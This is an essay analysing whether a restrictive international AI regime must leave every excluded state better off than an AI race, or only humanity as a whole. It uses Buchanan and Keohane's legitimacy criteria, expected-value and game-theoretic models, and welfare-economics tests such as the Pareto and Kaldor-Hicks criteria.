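# Must a restrictive AI regime benefit every state, or only humanity as a whole?

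## Comparative benefit and the states an AI regime leaves out

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would have states agree to restrict the most advanced systems. Some would let a few states keep developing such systems within agreed limits, and others would stop all development. Their supporters want to lower the risk of a global catastrophe, such as a pandemic engineered with the help of AI or the loss of human control over AI systems. One standard for judging such a regime is comparative benefit, which requires an institution to do better than the feasible alternative. People who accept this standard can still disagree about whose benefit counts.

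A mid-sized state with good universities, a national AI laboratory and a half-built data centre might plan to train its own advanced model within a few years, partly for the income and partly to avoid depending on foreign firms. If the United States and China then agreed to cap their own development, inspect each other and bar everyone else from training systems above a certain size, the state would lose its programme and whatever wealth, security and bargaining power the programme would have brought. If the agreement worked, the chance of a global AI catastrophe would fall sharply, for the state's people as much as for anyone. That added safety might or might not be worth more to the state than what it lost. If it were not, would the agreement have failed, or could gains elsewhere make up for the loss?

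Many governments have ambitions of this general kind. According to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the number of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025. India, Japan and Singapore are paying for domestic infrastructure and models, and French President Emmanuel Macron has invited several countries to pool their computing power and investment. A state-backed project need not aim at the most advanced systems, so the count overstates how many governments share the hopes of the state in the example.

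Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A restrictive regime is an international arrangement that limits who may develop frontier AI, or how far. The leading states run the regime and keep most of the control over frontier AI. At present, these would chiefly be the United States and China. An excluded state is one that the restrictions bind or affect, whether or not it has signed anything, but that lacks either an equal right to develop frontier AI or an equal say in the regime. Even under a halt that binds all states alike, a state is excluded if a few other governments write and enforce the rules. The race baseline, against which the regime is compared, is uncoordinated competition to develop frontier AI.

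Very few states have a frontier programme. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Companies produced more than 90 per cent of notable models, so a regime among states would in practice restrict firms.

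Many excluded states would therefore give up an option they had little prospect of using. Financial Express' *AI leadership remains concentrated in THESE countries, says World Bank* reports that the World Bank advises developing countries to adapt existing models to local needs instead of building frontier systems. The Bank also warns that these countries may come to depend on technologies they do not control. A regime that kept the present leaders in place could make that dependence permanent.

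### Legitimacy as the right to rule

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane made comparative benefit one of the conditions of an international institution's legitimacy. They had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the UN Security Council. Their essay doesn't discuss AI, but a restrictive AI regime would share the features that interest them, because its officials would issue rules, attach consequences to breaking them, and claim the authority to do so.

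An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. Buchanan and Keohane use the normative sense. On their account, the right to rule means that those who run the institution are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and that those under the rules have moral reasons to follow them, or at least not to interfere when others do. These reasons are "content-independent", meaning that they hold whatever one thinks of a particular rule. For example, a club member who has agreed to the club's rules has a reason to keep even one that she finds pointless. If an AI regime were legitimate in this sense, the mid-sized state would have a reason to respect the ban on training large models even if it thought that the leading states had set the size limit in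 the wrong place.

Legitimacy is deliberately less demanding than justice. People disagree too much about what justice requires for a standard of full justice to attract common support. Even if they agreed, withholding support from every unjust institution would defeat their purpose, because progress toward justice depends on institutions that work. An excluded state could accept a regime's right to rule and still complain that its terms are unfair. The appropriate response to such a complaint would be to reform the regime rather than reject it outright.

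Buchanan and Keohane's full standard presumptively requires the continuing consent of democratic states, but it does not give every state a veto. Canada, France and South Korea are democracies that a regime led by the United States and China could well exclude, and refusal by many such states would count against the regime before anyone had measured its benefits. The standard also includes three substantive criteria (minimal moral acceptability, comparative benefit and institutional integrity) and conditions about information.

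For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution is minimally morally acceptable if it does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, liberty and subsistence. A rule against training a large model would not by itself breach any of these rights, though some ways of enforcing it might. Buchanan and Keohane also warn that being able to supply a good does not prove that an institution owes it to anyone. So on this criterion, a regime would not become illegitimate merely because its members could have shared AI with excluded states and did not.

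Institutional integrity concerns how well the conduct of an institution's officials matches the goals and procedures they profess. The essay's main example is the Oil-for-Food Program, through which the UN let Iraq sell oil under supervision to pay for food in the 1990s. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates, and critics charged that UN bodies had not followed the organisation's own accountability procedures. The IMF is a less extreme case. Evidence from the political scientist Randall Stone indicates that its staff relaxed lending standards in the 1990s for countries with rich and powerful patrons.

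Buchanan and Keohane treat their criteria as what John Rawls called "counting principles": the more of them an institution satisfies, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. In extraordinary circumstances, an institution might fail one or two and still be legitimate if no other workable arrangement were within reach, having no institution would be bad enough, and those in charge appeared able and determined to correct the failure. Defenders of a restrictive AI regime would say that an AI race is about as bad as an alternative could be. They would still have to show that the leading states intended to correct the regime's failures.

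Outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether an institution meets any of these criteria, so Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution is presumptively illegitimate if its officials persistently withhold the information needed to judge it. This standard would be awkward for an AI regime, because the leading states would have security reasons to keep secret some of the evidence that the risk had fallen.

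### Whose benefit the criterion concerns

Buchanan and Keohane call comparative benefit relatively straightforward. They reason that the justification for global institutions is mainly instrumental. In their view, states should treat an institution's rules as binding, and individuals should support it or at least not interfere with it, basically because it provides "benefits that cannot otherwise be obtained". If an institution cannot perform the functions its defenders cite to justify it, its claim to rule weakens.

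The passage compares the institution both with having no institution, which for AI means the race baseline, and with a different institution. Legitimacy comes into question if another institution would provide significantly greater benefits, is feasible, can be reached without too great a burden, and is minimally morally acceptable. A rival AI treaty with better terms for excluded states might be such an alternative. Comparing the regime only with a race lets us ask who must benefit without also asking what better treaty states could have negotiated.

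Neither of Buchanan and Keohane's comparisons specifies who has to receive the benefits, and their argument works whether the recipient is each state or humanity as a whole. The benefits are supposed to give states a reason to take the rules as binding, and a government may fairly ask why a benefit to someone else gives it a reason to do so. But the reasons Buchanan and Keohane have in mind are moral ones, which they distinguish from self-interest, and what happens to other people can supply a moral reason. A government might have reason to obey a burdensome rule because it protects billions of foreigners.

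The gap between benefiting humanity as a whole and benefiting every state is easy to overlook in the situations they begin from. There, all states want some institution in a given field, such as trade regulation, and regard any of several candidates as better than none, disagreeing only about which to adopt. Since every state gains, adding up the benefits and checking them state by state lead to the same conclusion. Nobody can assume that much agreement about AI, because some governments might prefer the AI race to a regime that shuts them out of it.

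### Remarks that point each way

Other passages in the essay hint at conflicting answers. Buchanan and Keohane write that an institution may be entitled to rule even when its actions don't serve the rational self-interest of some of those under its rules. At face value, this permits a legitimate regime that leaves some state with a net loss. But the remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because it belongs to an argument that legitimacy is a moral notion and does not reduce to self-interest, and it could be true of a regime that left every state better off than the race baseline. A state might gain from the regime and gain still more by cheating, so compliance would go against its self-interest although the regime had done it no harm.

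Their allowance for grim alternatives better supports those who would accept a loss for one state. Even if comparative benefit did require a gain for each state, a regime that fell short could still be legitimate, provided the race was bad enough and the leading states were able and willing to correct the shortfall.

But they also write that institutions ought to meet "standards more demanding than mere mutual benefit", measured against the noninstitutional alternative. A state-by-state check would test for mutual benefit in this sense, and the word "mere" suggests that they consider it the minimum. They add, however, that institutions can deserve support without maximally serving our interests or meeting our highest moral standards. A party can still gain from an institution that falls short of the maximum. They never state whether an institution may also leave a party worse off than it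 would have been without one.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that the WTO's legitimacy suffers if it claims to provide the benefits of freer trade to all its members but consistently develops policies that exclude the weaker ones from those benefits. They make this point under institutional integrity, so the fault is the broken claim, not the failure to benefit every member. Whether an AI regime had the same fault would therefore depend on what its founders promised. If they announced from the start that its purpose was to prevent a catastrophe, and promised excluded states nothing more, leaving the mid-sized state worse off would break no promise. If they had presented the regime as good for every country, the same loss would count against its integrity, whatever comparative benefit means.

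Buchanan and Keohane also discuss how parties divide a gain that they all share. They report the familiar complaint that rich countries dominate global institutions and receive unjustifiably more of the benefits, even where everyone gains. They also observe that people want an environmental regime to distribute its costs fairly, as well as to cut air pollution to everyone's benefit. Air pollution is probably their closest parallel to AI risk, since a lower chance of catastrophe, like cleaner air, reaches people whether or not their state helped to bring it about. An AI regime could likewise leave every state better off than the race baseline and still divide the benefits or costs unfairly. Buchanan and Keohane leave open how unfair a regime would have to be before it lost legitimacy, because people disagree about whether fairness demands equality and, if so, equality of what.

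### Two readings of the criterion

Johan Karlsson Schaffer, then at the University of Oslo, criticised the standard for not specifying who must benefit. In *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* (2010), he asked "Comparative benefit for whom?" and gave the example of a regime to prevent irregular migration. Such a regime might benefit the governments of the rich countries migrants head for and the poor countries they leave, while harming would-be migrants and broader populations at both ends. A different migration regime might reverse the gains and losses. He argued that weighing benefits against disadvantages gives no guidance about legitimacy unless someone specifies whose benefits and disadvantages count.

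Karlsson Schaffer traced the problem to a conception of institutions that he called statist and utilitarian, in which institutions exist to benefit states and raise collective welfare. He thought this conception fit poorly with the theory's concern for individuals elsewhere, and that it obscured how far powerful states set the terms. The two labels suggest different answers about whose benefit counts. If institutions exist to benefit states, it makes sense to ask how each state fares. If they exist to raise total welfare, larger gains elsewhere can outweigh one state's loss. Neither label fits exactly, since Buchanan and Keohane mention individuals and other parties besides states and never propose adding up benefits. But the objection that they never specify who must benefit still holds, and it matters most for a regime that some states would rather do without.

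On the aggregate reading, a restrictive regime has comparative benefit if it leaves humanity as a whole better off than the race baseline would, even if some states lose. On the party-by-party reading, it has comparative benefit only if it leaves no affected state worse off than the race baseline would. Each reading has stricter and looser versions. The agreement between the United States and China has comparative benefit on the aggregate reading if the fall in risk outweighs everything the states together give up. On the party-by-party reading, it lacks comparative benefit if the mid-sized state suffers a net loss, however much the rest of the world gains.

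## How an excluded state can lose while the risk of catastrophe falls

An excluded state can end up worse off even though its people are less likely to die in a catastrophe. A short calculation that puts the state's added safety and its losses on one scale shows how this can happen and how large the losses must be.

### The expected-value model

Let a global AI catastrophe have a value of 0, and let the value of every other future be how much better it is than catastrophe. For any one state, let V-race be the value of its future if the race goes ahead without a catastrophe, and V-regime the value if the regime exists and no catastrophe happens. Both include everything the state's people care about, including their lives, incomes, safety and independence, not only what AI adds. Let p be the chance of catastrophe in the race and q the chance under the regime, over the same period.

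To get an expected value, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Catastrophe contributes nothing because its value is 0, so only one term remains in each case:

- Race baseline: (1 − p) × V-race
- Restrictive regime: (1 − q) × V-regime

The state loses from the regime when the second figure is smaller than the first. Rearranged, it loses when

V-regime / V-race < (1 − p) / (1 − q).

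The left side is the share of its value that the state keeps under the regime. The right side is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the race, divided by the chance of avoiding it under the regime. If the regime lowers the risk, the right side is less than 1, so a state can lose some of that value and still be better off.

Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent in the race and 2 per cent under the regime, and consider three states. The future of a leading state is worth 1,000 with or without the regime. An adopter uses AI systems built elsewhere and never planned to build frontier AI, and its future is worth 100 either way. The mid-sized state with the half-built data centre has a future worth 100 in the race, but only 85 once it has lost its programme and what would have come with it. (The adopter has no equal say in the regime, so it is an excluded state too, but exclusion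 costs it nothing.)

| State | Value without catastrophe, race | Value without catastrophe, regime | Expected value, race | Expected value, regime | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 980 | +80 |
| Adopter | 100 | 100 | 90 | 98 | +8 |
| Mid-sized state | 100 | 85 | 90 | 83.3 | −6.7 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,185 | 1,080 | 1,161.3 | +81.3 |

The regime reduces the risk of catastrophe by the same amount for the mid-sized state's people as for everyone else. That safety is worth 8 to them, as it is to the adopter. But they lose 15 from the restrictions in the 98 per cent of cases where no catastrophe happens, or 14.7 on average, so their average net loss is 6.7.

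Nearly all of the rise in the total comes from the leading state. The total would still rise slightly even if the regime treated 13 states as it treats the mid-sized one. Calculating the total requires a common scale for comparing what different peoples value, and it involves weighting the leading state ten times as heavily as the others. The condition for a single state's loss requires neither, because it involves comparing the state only with itself.

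The example also assumes, generously, that the leading state gives up nothing. If that state lost 5 per cent of its value to a cap on its own development, it would still do better under the regime, with 931 against 900 in the race. A complete halt might reduce its value much more, and then it could lose too.

### How much a state can give up

A state can give up at most (p − q) / (1 − q) of its value without losing overall. With the figures above, this break-even loss is 0.08 / 0.98, or about 8 per cent.

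This is 8 per cent of everything the state's people value, which is far more than 8 per cent of their gains from AI. If AI would supply a tenth of all the value in the mid-sized state's future, the state could lose four-fifths of its AI gains and still be slightly better off. Exclusion would hurt it overall only if the restrictions took away nearly all of those gains or damaged something else its people value.

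How much a state can lose and still benefit overall depends heavily on how well the regime works. The following figures hold the risk of catastrophe in the race at 10 per cent.

| Chance of catastrophe under the regime | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| 9% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 2% | 8.2% |
| 0% | 10% |

A regime that cuts the risk only from 10 to 9 per cent would therefore harm any state that it cost more than about 1 per cent of its value. This could happen if inspectors missed secret projects, or if the leading states kept developing dangerous systems themselves while restricting everyone else. At the other end, even a perfect regime is worth no more to a state than the risk it removes. When that risk is 10 per cent, a state that gives up 15 per cent of its value loses however well the regime works. (A government that puts the risk lower than 10 per cent will also put the break-even loss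 lower.)

Political subordination is the most plausible way to lose more than 8 per cent. If the leading states used their control of frontier AI to dictate other countries' defence, trade or laws, many people would think they had lost more than that. However, an AI race could also end in subordination. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the superpowers carries three dangers: a rival could win, the race could set off a war, and humanity could lose control of AI. They add that a state with a decisive advantage could turn international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", where anarchy means that no authority stands above states. Analysts they cite doubt that any such advantage would last, because rivals could find countermeasures or steal the technology.

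V-race should include the possibility that one state comes to dominate the rest, which can reverse the result. Suppose that, if the race avoids catastrophe, there is a 30 per cent chance of such dominance, and that it would cost the mid-sized state 40 per cent of its value. V-race then falls from 100 to 88, and the race is worth 79.2 to the state after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. The regime, at 83.3, is now better for it, provided that the 85 already allows for any subordination under the regime. An excluded state that claims to have lost because of the leading states' power under the regime therefore has to show that they would have had less power over it in a race.

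A state can also lose because the catastrophe would fall mostly on others. The model gives catastrophe a value of 0 for every state, which suits human extinction but not every disaster. If a catastrophe would destroy only a quarter of the state's value, the risks of 10 and 2 per cent are equivalent to risks of 2.5 and 0.5 per cent of losing everything, and the state's break-even loss falls to 2 per cent. A remote island that could close its ports to an engineered pandemic might be in this position. The island would probably have no such protection if humans lost control of AI systems altogether.

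### What the restrictions could take away

The most obvious loss is a domestic AI industry, with its profits, tax revenue and skilled jobs. In most countries this industry is small, because researchers and computing power are concentrated in the two leading states, the United States and China. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), a summary of an essay by Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University, mentions a Carnegie Endowment study of more than 10,000 researchers who published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Three-quarters of them worked for employers in those two countries.

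Some states without frontier programmes still earn a lot from the race, however. According to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*, the IMF raised its October 2026 forecasts for some countries that supply AI hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. A regime that slowed the building of data centres would cost these countries export income even if they never meant to train a large model. A real adopter might therefore not keep its full 100 under the regime.

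Excluded states would also depend on the leading states for the price and terms of advanced AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* warns that available tools may not suit developing countries' needs. But it also sees an advantage in having a few companies build the most advanced models, because other countries can then customise one without spending billions of dollars to create it. How well this works depends partly on competition between suppliers. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, observe that the cost of using advanced models through their developers' online services is falling rapidly as companies try to reach new markets. A regime that licensed only a handful of developers might slow or end that fall, especially if the licence holders no longer feared new rivals.

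A supplier's terms can also worsen after a country has committed to its technology. The editorial *AI की वैश्विक होड़ में भारत की चुनौती*, in the Hindi-language newspaper Jansatta, points out that a country may have to fit its data centres, software, training and public administration to one supplier's technology, and that leaving later is expensive. This can happen in a race too, and the regime would make it worse only if it left the country with fewer suppliers to choose from at the start.

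Security is harder to assess. Rendall and colleagues note that AI could improve cyber defence but is also a potent tool for undermining it. A state barred from building the strongest systems would have to rely on a leading state for protection against them, and might have to offer votes, military bases or trade concessions in return. Clare and colleagues mention proposals to share defensive AI internationally, for example to strengthen cybersecurity or detect emerging pandemics. Sharing would reduce the danger, but they also warn that some arrangements create dependencies that a frontier state can use to influence the recipient.

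Rivalry between the leading states currently gives other countries some bargaining power. According to Jansatta, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on chips, minerals and AI, in June 2026, and became a founding member of the Chinese-initiated World AI Cooperation Organisation in July. In the same period it signed agreements for a data-centre project worth about 10 billion dollars with partners linked to American companies. Kazakhstan can do this because two powers want its cooperation. A deal between Washington and Beijing might give each less reason to make offers to countries like Kazakhstan, although they could still compete for customers while cooperating on safety. Countries also have a growing choice of AI suppliers outside the United States and China. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies,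 lists India and the Gulf states among them. A regime that barred these new suppliers from the frontier would also narrow their customers' choices.

The supply of open-weight models could shrink as well. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them without asking permission. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 such language models, mainly through downloads from the website Hugging Face. Between November 2023 and March 2026, Chinese models were downloaded 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. American and Chinese models accounted for about 92 per cent of these downloads, so the two governments could cut off most of the world's new open models by agreement.

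A cap aimed at the largest systems need not go that far. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, made up about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted. Downloaded copies would also remain useful after a ban on new ones, at least until they fell too far behind. Excluded states would lose most if the leading states treated open publication itself as the danger, on the grounds that anyone can alter a published model and nobody can recall it.

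There is less evidence about who uses these models. Lambert and Brand sort downloads by where the model's maker has its headquarters, not by where the user lives, and automated software inflates the counts. Clare and colleagues report that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models, but this doesn't show how much poorer countries rely on them. Poorer countries may rely on them because, according to the notes to Sinica Podcast's interview with Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, *The U.S. Wants Global South Countries to Reject Chinese AI. Will They?*, many of these countries often care more about affordability, customisation and control over data than about having the most powerful model, and open-weight models offer that flexibility.

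### How large the losses might be

By most estimates, poorer countries gain less from AI and so have less of that gain to lose. *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), models the world economy using differences in how much of each country's economy AI affects, how prepared the country is to use it, and what access it has to data and technology. It finds that the boost to growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, reaches a similar conclusion about the short run. Industries that rely on knowledge and skilled labour gain most from generative AI, and richer countries have more of them.

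World Bank figures look more even. The Bank estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7 per cent in high-income countries (Rediff, *World Bank*, 2026). Only 4.5 per cent of jobs in poorer countries are at risk of automation, against 14.2 per cent in rich ones. But these are shares of jobs that AI could affect, while the IMF and Bank for International Settlements papers estimate growth, which also depends on whether firms have the electricity, skills and data to use AI.

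Actual use is spread much less evenly across countries than potential use. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) cites a finding that low-income countries accounted for less than 1 per cent of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024. It also cites Microsoft figures showing that adoption grew twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South in the second half of 2025. Counts of website visits exclude people who run models on their own machines, so they may understate use in places where open-weight models are popular.

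Daily Sabah's *AI gives lifeline to developing nations in weak growth era* reports an IMF estimate that AI could enlarge sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4 per cent over a decade under the right circumstances. Even if a regime took away that whole gain, the region's income would be less than 4 per cent lower than in the race, roughly half the 8 per cent threshold. If income stood for everything people value, the region would still benefit from a cut in risk from 10 to 2 per cent. If the regime cut risk only to 9 per cent, losing a third of the gain would be enough to make the region worse off.

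The losses could build up over time. Financial Express' *How AI could boost global growth* reports an IMF estimate that effective adoption could add up to 0.5 per cent a year to global growth over the medium term. A country that missed half a percentage point of growth every year would, after 17 years, be about 8 per cent poorer than it might have been. A temporary cap would therefore be much easier to accept than a permanent one.

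All of these estimates may be too low here, because they concern AI much as it now exists. The regime is meant to prevent a race towards systems powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe, and such systems might bring far larger gains. If they would double a country's income from 100 to 200, and the regime withheld a fifth of the increase, the country would have 180 instead of 200. That loss of 10 per cent is more than a cut in the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 2 per cent could make up for. Somebody who expects AI to transform the economy therefore has more reason to worry about both the race and the income lost through exclusion.

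### A race with only two states

The three-state example takes the race and its risks as given. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when states would choose to stop racing. Their preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, models two states that could develop artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant areas. Each state chooses to pause or race. In the model, the risk of catastrophe is zero if the eventual winner paused and 15 per cent if it raced.

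The 15 per cent figure is based on surveys of AI researchers, though no survey gives that exact number. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents to one large survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes such as extinction or a permanent loss of control, while median estimates for extinction alone are often around 5 per cent. If the race carried a 15 per cent risk and a regime removed all of it, the mid-sized state in the example above would break even, with 85 in either case.

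A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W is 0, losing costs nothing, perhaps because the benefits of the technology spread to everyone. If W is 1, the winner takes all. A catastrophe gives both states −C, and C can be greater than 1 because ruin may be much worse than losing. A state's expected payoff is

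P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C],

where s is the chance that the state avoids a catastrophe if it wins, and r is the chance that its rival avoids one if the rival wins. Each equals 1 for a state that paused and 0.85 for a state that raced. The chance of winning depends on how far ahead the state is, how uncertain the technology is, and whether it raced while its rival paused.

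The model has four possible results. In Safe Harmony, both states pause because catastrophe would be so bad. In Preemption, both race because each fears the other's lead more than catastrophe. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on whether they can reassure each other. In Subversion, the state in front pauses, but the one behind races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

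For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with fairly little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the paper's formulas give Preemption when C is below about 1.6, Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. If W falls to 0.7, losing is less bad, so pausing becomes easier and the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If one state is so far ahead that it would win 95 per cent of the time, the formulas give Subversion for every value of C up to about 3.9.

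Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, contrary to a common objection. But both states in their model choose for themselves, so neither is subject to a ban written by others. They use only two players on the grounds that few countries have the computing power and talent to compete, and they leave a version with more players to future work. They expect that adding players would make pausing rational in fewer cases, but that prediction concerns additional competitors, not states that are affected without competing.

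The model can include a third state with a small chance P of winning the race. In the winner-takes-all case, racing is worth 0.85P − 0.15C to that state. If the other two pause and bar it from competing, it gets 0, the payoff for losing safely. The ban therefore makes it worse off only if 0.85P exceeds 0.15C. A state with a 5 per cent chance of winning would be worse off only if C were below about 0.28, which would make a catastrophe little worse than losing safely. The state might do better still by racing while the others paused, but that outcome depends on their restraint, so it is not the race baseline.

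This extension probably understates the harm of exclusion, because it gives the loser the same payoff whether the leading states race or cooperate. Under a regime, an excluded state might face higher prices, fewer open models and less bargaining power than the loser of a race would. But the extra harm would have to be large for the state to be better off with a race. If W is 0.5 and C is 2, the race is worth 0.125 to a state with no chance of winning. An agreement between the other two is worth 0.5 to it if losing is no worse under the agreement than in the race, so the extra harm would have to remove more than three-quarters of that value.

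## Five tests of whether a regime beats the alternative

In the three-state example, the regime leaves the leading state 80 better off than the race would and the adopter 8 better off, but it leaves the mid-sized state 6.7 worse off. People who agree on these figures can still disagree about whether the regime beats the race, because they may combine different parties' gains and losses in different ways. Economists have debated how to combine them since the 1930s, mostly in disputes over tariffs and taxes, and philosophers have added rules of their own. Five of the resulting tests matter here.

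For each state, let x be its expected value in the race and y its expected value under the regime. The state's gain from the regime is y − x, which is negative if the state loses. For the mid-sized state, x is 90 and y is 83.3, so it loses 6.7.

### No state worse off

In its simplest form, the party-by-party test requires y to be at least as large as x for every affected state. The idea goes back to the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. According to the History of Economic Thought Website's *The Paretian System*, Pareto strongly opposed comparing different people's levels of satisfaction. His approach and this test both avoid such comparisons.

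The regime fails because 83.3 is less than 90. It would also fail if the mid-sized state lost only 0.1 and the leading state gained 8,000.

The Pareto principle alone would not favour the race over the regime. Moving from the regime back to the race would hurt the leading state and the adopter, so neither arrangement is a Pareto improvement on the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, the principle generally gives no verdict on public policy because most policies hurt somebody. The party-by-party test nevertheless fails the regime, because it treats the race as the baseline and requires a justification for any departure from it.

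### Counting payments that states actually make

A second version of the test counts payments between states as part of the regime. Let t be the payment a state receives, which is negative if the state pays. The regime passes if y + t is at least x for every state and the values of t sum to no more than zero, so that states receive no more in total than other states pay.

The mid-sized state needs a transfer t of at least 6.7. The leading state could pay up to 80 before the regime became worse for it than the race. If it pays exactly 6.7, it ends up with 973.3, the adopter has 98 and the mid-sized state is back at 90. A promised transfer has to be discounted by the chance that it won't be paid. If the leading state promises 10 but has only a 50 per cent chance of paying, the promise is worth 5 on average and the regime still fails.

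The British economist John Hicks proposed judging policies in roughly this way. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939), he wrote that every simple economic reform inflicts a loss on someone, and that economists should get used to considering each reform together with some measure of compensation and counting the effects of both. If the best available way of paying compensation wastes resources, the waste counts against the reform and may outweigh a small gain. The regime in the example leaves a large margin for such waste. The states together could waste as much as 81.3 on administering payments before at least one of them had to end up worse off than in the race.

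### Compensation that could be paid

For Hicks, as for the economist Nicholas Kaldor, a reform passes if the gainers could compensate the losers and still be better off. Hicks did not think that governments must always pay this compensation. He regarded that as a question of distribution on which no principle could win general agreement.

In the 1930s Lionel Robbins argued that economists have no scientific basis for comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Roy Harrod replied that, if so, they could not recommend even the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain. Repeal in 1846 had made bread cheaper but hurt landowners. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Kaldor answered that an economist need only show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating the landowners.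 Whether the landowners should actually be compensated was "a political question".

The formula is almost the same as for actual payments, but here the payments only have to be possible. The regime passes if some set of payments t, adding up to zero, would leave y + t at least as large as x for every state and larger for at least one. In the example, the leading state could pay the mid-sized state 6.7 and still be 73.3 ahead, so the regime passes even though the mid-sized state is paid nothing and stays at 83.3.

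Under a reverse version of this test, a change passes if the losers could not have paid the gainers to give it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this version to Hicks, although the condition in his 1939 essay is the same as Kaldor's. The race is worth only 6.7 more than the regime to the mid-sized state, so it would offer at most 6.7 to keep the race going. The leading state would want 80 to give up the regime and the adopter would want 8, so the regime passes this version too.

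The encyclopedia points out that the hypothetical compensation test makes a difference only when the gainers don't compensate the losers, who are then left worse off. If the gainers do compensate them, nobody loses and Pareto's principle is enough to approve the change.

### Adding up gains and losses

The aggregate test leaves out payments. In its plain form, the regime passes if the sum of every state's y is greater than the sum of every state's x. The first sum is greater by 81.3, so the regime passes. Utilitarians since Jeremy Bentham have judged policies by adding up happiness or well-being.

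A plain total counts every unit equally no matter who gets it. Hicks objected that nobody can form an aggregate without weighting its parts, and that equal weights are just one possible system. Someone might, for instance, count the mid-sized state's loss more heavily because the restriction falls on it alone. If its loss counts k times as much as the others' gains, the weighted change is 88 − 6.7k, which stays positive until k reaches about 13.

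Philosophers more often base the weights on how well off people are. The view known as prioritarianism, which became prominent through a 1991 lecture by Derek Parfit, gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) puts each person's lifetime well-being, w, through a function g and adds up the results:

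g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

The function g rises with w but flattens, so an extra unit adds more for someone who has little than for someone who has a lot. If g doesn't flatten, the result is a plain total.

Suppose we treat each state in the example as one person, with its expected value as its well-being, and give an extra unit more weight the less a state already has. If the weight is inversely proportional to what a state has, a unit counts ten times as much to a state at 90 as to one at 900, and the regime passes comfortably. If the weight is inversely proportional to the square of what a state has, the unit counts 100 times as much, and the regime passes narrowly. If the weight is inversely proportional to the cube, the unit counts 1,000 times as much, and the regime fails.

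The regime beats the race even under such heavy weights because the race leaves the adopter as badly off as the mid-sized state. Favouring the worse off therefore gives more weight to both the adopter's gain of 8 and the mid-sized state's loss of 6.7. The break-even figure of 13 applies only if the adopter's gain counts no more than the leading state's.

Prioritarians would also object to treating states as people. If the leading state has ten times the population of each of the others, its 900 is the same average per person as the adopter's 90. Averages would then give no reason to favour the smaller states.

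### When possible compensation and the total disagree

If states can transfer value without loss, so that the receiver gains exactly what the giver gives up, hypothetical compensation and the plain total always agree. When the gains exceed the losses, the gainers can repay each loser in full and have something left over. When the losses exceed the gains, the gainers cannot fully repay everyone. In the example, the gains of 88 cover the loss of 6.7 and leave 81.3, which is also the rise in the total.

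Real payments often lose value on the way. For example, a leading state might supply computing power that the mid-sized state lacks the electricity or engineers to use. If only a fraction f of each payment's value arrives, the other two states can deliver at most 88f between them, and full compensation is possible only if f is at least 7.6 per cent. Below that, the regime fails the hypothetical compensation test, although the total is still 81.3 higher than in the race. The regime would also fail the test if the mid-sized state's people had lost some of their political independence and no payment the other states could make would compensate for it.

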